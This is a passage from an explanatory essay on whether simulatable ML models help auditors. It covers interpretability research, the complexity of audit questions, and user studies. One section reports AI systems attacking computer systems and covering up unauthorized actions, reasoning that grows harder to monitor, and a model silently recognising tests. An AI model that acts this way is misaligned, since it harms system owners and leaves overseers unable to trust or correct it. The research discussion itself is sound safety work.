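Automated simulators may still be useful for discarding bad explanations before a study with people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* recommends testing mainly on the classifier's mistakes, including a fake explanation as a control, and using several simulators. Comparing the simulators with human readers on some of the same items would show how far their results apply to people.

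### The retreat from complete explanations

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into readable components and describing how they work together. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described its own turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

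Lindsey's other reasons concern how models behave now. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to find out. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Written reasoning is the only part of these models' work that a person can follow step by step, so these changes also make the models harder to simulate.

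The team has had more success translating a model's internal state into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One turns the list of numbers inside the model at a given moment into a description in words, and the other reconstructs the numbers from that description. The more accurate the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output.

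An auditor can learn from a description of this kind what a model is representing at one point, but not the steps that lead from there to the output. The training also doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, although they became more informative as it went on. A 1,000-token conversation in a 60-layer model has 60,000 internal states, and reading a description of each would take about 167 hours at ten seconds per description. Someone therefore has to choose which to read, or leave the reading to software. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

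## Does being able to simulate a model help an auditor find what is wrong with it?

The main argument for simulatability as a target is that people can test it. Timing a few dozen clerks could disprove a designer's claim that clerks can work out a model's output within a minute, but it is unclear what would count as evidence against the claim that a model is "understandable". Friedler and colleagues wanted a falsifiable definition for this reason. They treat simulatability as necessary for interpretability but not sufficient.

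A defence attorney whose client has received a risk score from a model may want to check the score and argue about how it would change if the facts were slightly different. Suppose the model adds 2 points for being under 25, 1 for each conviction and 3 for a missed court date, and that 7 points count as high risk. The court file gives the client a score of 7. The client is 24, has one conviction and missed one court date, so the attorney gets 2 + 1 + 3 = 6, which is below the high-risk threshold, and has found a mistake. The attorney can also argue that the score will drop to 4 when the client turns 25.

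In this case the court applied the formula incorrectly. The attorney can't tell from the sum whether a missed court date deserves three points, or whether the score predicts anything. The apartment experiments also showed that people who can follow a model can still miss its mistakes.

### One input and all inputs

Auditors often need to know whether a model ever does something, and they can't learn that by running it on one input. Suppose a model takes 20 yes-no facts about a patient and recommends a double dose only if 60 clauses are all true. Each clause lists three conditions, such as "the patient is an adult, or has a fever, or does not take blood thinners", and is true if at least one holds. At one clause per second, a person can check one patient in at most a minute.

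There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible patients. Checking every clause for all of them would take 63 million steps, or two years without a break. An auditor who moved on at the first false clause would finish sooner. If the clauses were random, each would be false for one patient in eight, so the auditor would check about eight clauses per patient and finish in 97 days. Checking a random sample of patients would be quicker but unreliable. With random clauses, about 350 of the possible patients would get the double dose on average, and a sample of 299 would include one of them less than 10% of the time.

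Finding an input that makes every clause true is the satisfiability problem. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues call it the prototypical NP-complete problem. Anyone can quickly check a proposed solution to such a problem. But if P ≠ NP, as computer scientists widely believe, no method can quickly find a solution, or rule one out, for every formula.

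The example is small enough for a computer to try every input. A computer that checks a billion clauses per second would need less than a tenth of a second for 20 facts, about 18 hours for 40, and about 2,200 years for 60. Good software avoids trying every input and is often much faster, but it isn't guaranteed to be. A limit on the number of inputs can therefore make a question about all inputs easy for a computer, even when it is far too much work for a person.

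Decision trees make this question easy because an auditor can read the answer from the leaves. If a leaf recommends a double dose and the tests on its path don't contradict one another, some possible patient would get that dose. But the work grows with the number of leaves, which can be very large. The chain of ten four-NAND circuits described earlier uses 40 gates to test whether an odd number of its 11 inputs are 1. A tree for the same function needs 2,048 leaves, because changing any input changes the answer. Rewriting a small formula as a tree can therefore simplify the check but make the model much larger.

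### Which questions are hard for which models

Barceló and colleagues compared types of model by how quickly a computer can answer questions about them. They concentrated on questions about single decisions. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) extended the analysis to questions about all inputs. Both papers use models with yes-no inputs and outputs.

In the earlier loan tree, changing one fact, such as the income, was enough to reverse the example applicant's approval. The payment record and the income are the smallest set of facts that settles that approval, because the deposit can't affect the outcome once those two are fixed.

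In the table, "fast" means that computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means that no method is fast for every model of that type unless P = NP.

| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses this decision? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of facts that settles this decision? | Hard | Fast | Hard |
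| What is the smallest set of features that settles every decision? | Fast | Hard | Hard |
| Does this feature ever affect a decision? | Fast | Hard | Hard |
| What share of possible inputs gets a yes? | Fast | Hard | Hard |

The linear model's results are surprising because its weights are visible. Suppose a lender's score gives 5, 3 and 2 points for three good facts about an applicant and 1 point for being male, and the lender approves anyone with at least 7 points. The point for being male can matter only to someone with exactly 6 points from the other facts. No combination of 5, 3 and 2 adds up to 6, so sex never affects a decision. If the threshold were 6, sex would decide the outcome for every applicant with 5 points from the other facts. The weight is the same in both cases, and running the model on one applicant doesn't reveal the difference.

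An auditor has only eight combinations to check with three other facts, but more than a billion with 30. Bassan and colleagues prove that such questions are hard by linking them to the subset-sum problem, which involves deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total.

Small whole-number weights make the problem much easier. If 30 features have weights between −10 and 10, there are at most 301 possible totals, and a computer can list the ones that occur by adding one feature at a time. Barceló and colleagues use a similar method to count the inputs that get a yes. This is a good reason to prefer scoring systems like the ones SLIM produces, besides their being easy to add up by hand.

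For decision trees, finding the smallest set of features that determines the output is harder for one input than for all inputs. A single decision can have a huge number of minimal sets, meaning sets that would no longer determine the output if any feature were removed. For example, if a model outputs yes when at least 10 of 20 features are true, and all 20 are true, then any 10 of them determine the output, which gives 184,756 minimal sets. The model as a whole has only one minimal set, which contains every feature that can affect its output. Bassan and colleagues prove that this holds for any model whose output varies, so a computer can find the set by testing the features one at a time.

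All five questions are hard to answer for neural networks because a network can be built to compute the same thing as any logic circuit. A unit that calculates 1 − x is a NOT gate, since it turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. A unit that adds three inputs, subtracts 2 and replaces negative results with zero is an AND gate. A designer can therefore turn the 60-clause formula into a small network, so checking whether any patient gets a double dose is no easier for networks in general than for formulas.

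Barceló and colleagues also have a result relevant to depth budgets. Under some further assumptions, finding the smallest change that reverses a decision is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. This supports the common view that deep networks are harder to interpret, but it doesn't show whether 7 layers are worse than 6.

These results describe how a computer's worst-case time grows as models get larger. None of them gives a size limit, and Barceló and colleagues don't claim that this growth is the right definition of interpretability. Questions about a tree with a million leaves count as fast to answer, although a person would need almost two years of full-time work to read it. The four-feature lending score belongs to a type that counts as hard, although a person can settle the question about sex with eight short sums. The results are more useful for judging what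 happens when a designer relaxes a limit. Adding one feature to a linear model can double the number of combinations to check. The method that Bassan and colleagues use for trees compares pairs of leaves, so doubling the leaves only about quadruples the work.

### Predicting without knowing the rule

A person may predict a model's output correctly without being able to say what the model does. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* reports an experiment that measured both abilities in 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree.

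Participants saw wavy lines that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. Each line contained either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) at a random position, hidden among random bumps of similar size. A heatmap highlighted the part of the line that supposedly determined the class, but it didn't show whether to look for a peak or a valley. For one group, the highlighting covered exactly the right part. For the other three, the researchers shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped the right part. Participants guessed the AI's answer for 20 lines with feedback and then for 20 without. Finally, they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

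| Correctness of the highlighting | Participants | Average accuracy without feedback | Named the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would give 50%, so the two groups with the worst highlighting learned almost nothing. The average for the best group is misleading because it combines people who did very well with people who were close to guessing. In that group, 23 people got at least 16 of the 20 answers right, but only 12 of them named the rule. Nine described a wrong rule, and two reported no pattern.

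Only 37 of the 200 participants across all four groups named the rule. Some of the others may have known it but struggled to describe it, since the rule was a shape in a wavy line. The count also depends on how the researchers classified short written answers, and two researchers working separately agreed on 86.5% of them. Even so, an auditor who can predict a model's output but can't describe its rule will find it hard to report what is wrong with the model.

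People's impressions of how well they understand an AI are not a good substitute for a test. In the group with 55% correct highlighting, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group as a whole did little better than chance.

The results fit the view that simulation is a minimum condition. With fully correct highlighting, 12 of the 14 people who named the rule also predicted at least 80% of the answers. With 85% correct highlighting, only 8 of the 17 who named it did, perhaps because they knew what to look for but the heatmap partly highlighted the wrong place.

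This experiment is a harder test than most audits of small models would be, because participants had to discover the rule from examples, while an auditor with a decision tree has the rule on paper. But following written steps doesn't guarantee understanding. A person can run the four-NAND circuit correctly on every input without noticing what it tests for.

An organisation could therefore ask auditors to state the rule as well as predict outputs. It could also choose test inputs on which likely misunderstandings give the wrong answer. In this experiment, a line that falls overall but has a peak in the highlighted part would catch people who thought the AI looked for rising lines. Such a test would still not show whether auditors can find faults, because the simulated AI was always right.

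### Short rules and convincing rules

Simplicity can also conflict with other things people want from a model. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* distinguishes three of them. A model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes applying it to new cases, which is close to simulatability. It is more justifiable if it conflicts less with what they already know, and more plausible if they are more likely to accept it.

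Alex Freitas has pointed out several drawbacks of using model size as the only measure of interpretability. One is that a small model can be easy to simulate but still a poor explanation. A rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered days is easy to understand but can't be justified. A model that always gives the most common answer is even easier to simulate, since it takes no steps, but few people would accept it as an explanation.

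In the paper's experiments, 390 people made nearly 3,000 judgments, each comparing a short rule with a long one that applied to a similar number of cases. The rules were about traffic accidents, quality of life in cities, film ratings and poisonous mushrooms. The weak preference for longer rules appeared in two of these four domains.

This is a reason to be careful about short explanations for the public, but it is weak evidence against size limits for auditors. The researchers told participants that they didn't need to check whether the rules were correct, and chose topics on which people could not reliably judge this. The experiments therefore measured how convincing a rule seems. The researchers connect the results to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed claim to be more probable than a general one that includes it. An auditor needs protection from that kind of error.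 If a short rule seems implausible, the auditor has a reason to investigate it, and extra conditions that make it more convincing could hide the problem.

Justifiability is more useful for audits, because a conflict between the model and existing knowledge may be a fault. The paper cites a 2001 study by Pazzani and colleagues in which experts found rules more acceptable when the rules respected known directions of effect. A lender might require, for example, that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal. This must hold for every input, so an auditor has to read the whole model or check it with software, rather than just run it on a few applicants.

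### When a black box seems easier

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) provides the strongest apparent evidence against simple models. It tested models for two public-policy tasks, predicting which Portuguese students would fail and which houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000. Each study had 168 participants, who worked in education for the student task and in property for the housing task.

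Each participant saw one interpretable model and one black box. The interpretable model was either a decision tree with its diagram or a linear model with its formula. The black box was a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees. Some participants also saw a SHAP chart, which shows how much each feature contributed to a particular prediction. Everyone learned which features mattered most to the model overall. They then predicted the model's output for one student or house and named its most important feature.

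On average, people predicted the black boxes about as well as the interpretable models. In the education study, they did best with the black box that had no chart. They also rated the interpretable models as more confusing. Bell and colleagues suggest that extra information can overwhelm people. They conclude that users can understand what a system does without knowing how it works, as they do with a television.

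But people could have made these predictions from what they already knew about the task. The types of model tested were right in 82% to 89% of cases, so a teacher who was good at judging which students would fail would often predict the output without using the formula. The study used only four profiles, and each person made one prediction per model. In the education study, people spent an average of less than nine minutes on the questions about both models, which left little time for calculation. The results show that professionals given a formula or a tree may not use it, but not that a black box would be as easy to predict where it makes unusual mistakes.

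When asked which feature was most important, many people who saw a tree chose the one at its root or at the end of a branch, even though the instructions had told them which features mattered most. Some may have misread the question, since they were looking at a single profile but had to answer for the whole model. Still, an auditor who can follow every path in a tree may misjudge which features drive its decisions. Training auditors to identify those features would probably help more than making the tree smaller.

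### Faults that simulation can't reveal

While they were building the models, Bell and colleagues found three problems that show how much the right method depends on the fault:

- The housing models relied most on zip codes, which are closely linked to race in the United States. The researchers removed them, partly because of concerns about discrimination. An auditor could find this problem by reading a list of important features, without running the model.
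- The student data counted absences and failed classes over all three years, including the year that the models had to predict. This made the models look more accurate than they would be in use. Someone could simulate such a model perfectly and never notice, because the fault lies in how the data were collected.
- The education models were more accurate for some groups of students than for others, by sex and by parents' education. To find this, an auditor has to compare predictions with real outcomes, which is equally possible with a black box.

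Different tasks also need different kinds of explanation. Nofshin and colleagues compared forward simulation, counterfactual simulation and a check for forbidden features, such as gender in a loan decision. In their studies with simulated and real users, faithful explanations, which accurately reflect what the model does, helped with forward simulation and with the check for forbidden features. For counterfactual simulation, robust explanations, which change little when the input changes slightly, helped more. A short explanation could leave out a small but illegal influence, so someone checking for forbidden features may need every detail, which they can get from the model itself if it is small enough to read.

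The table lists the limit or other criterion that each auditing task needs. A size limit is most useful for the first four tasks. It may make the last three easier, but it can't replace the evidence in the right-hand column.

| Auditing task | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Recompute one decision | A limit on the steps for one input |
| Find a change that would reverse a decision | A small model, or software for trees and linear models |
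| Find out whether a feature ever affects a decision | A limit on total size, or software with a limit on the number of inputs |
| Find out whether any input leads to a dangerous output | A limit on leaves for trees, or a search by software for other models |
| Judge whether the model's rule is reasonable | Knowledge of the subject, and a test of whether the auditor can state the rule |
| Compare error rates between groups | Records of real outcomes |
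| Find faults in the training data | Records of how and when each feature was measured |
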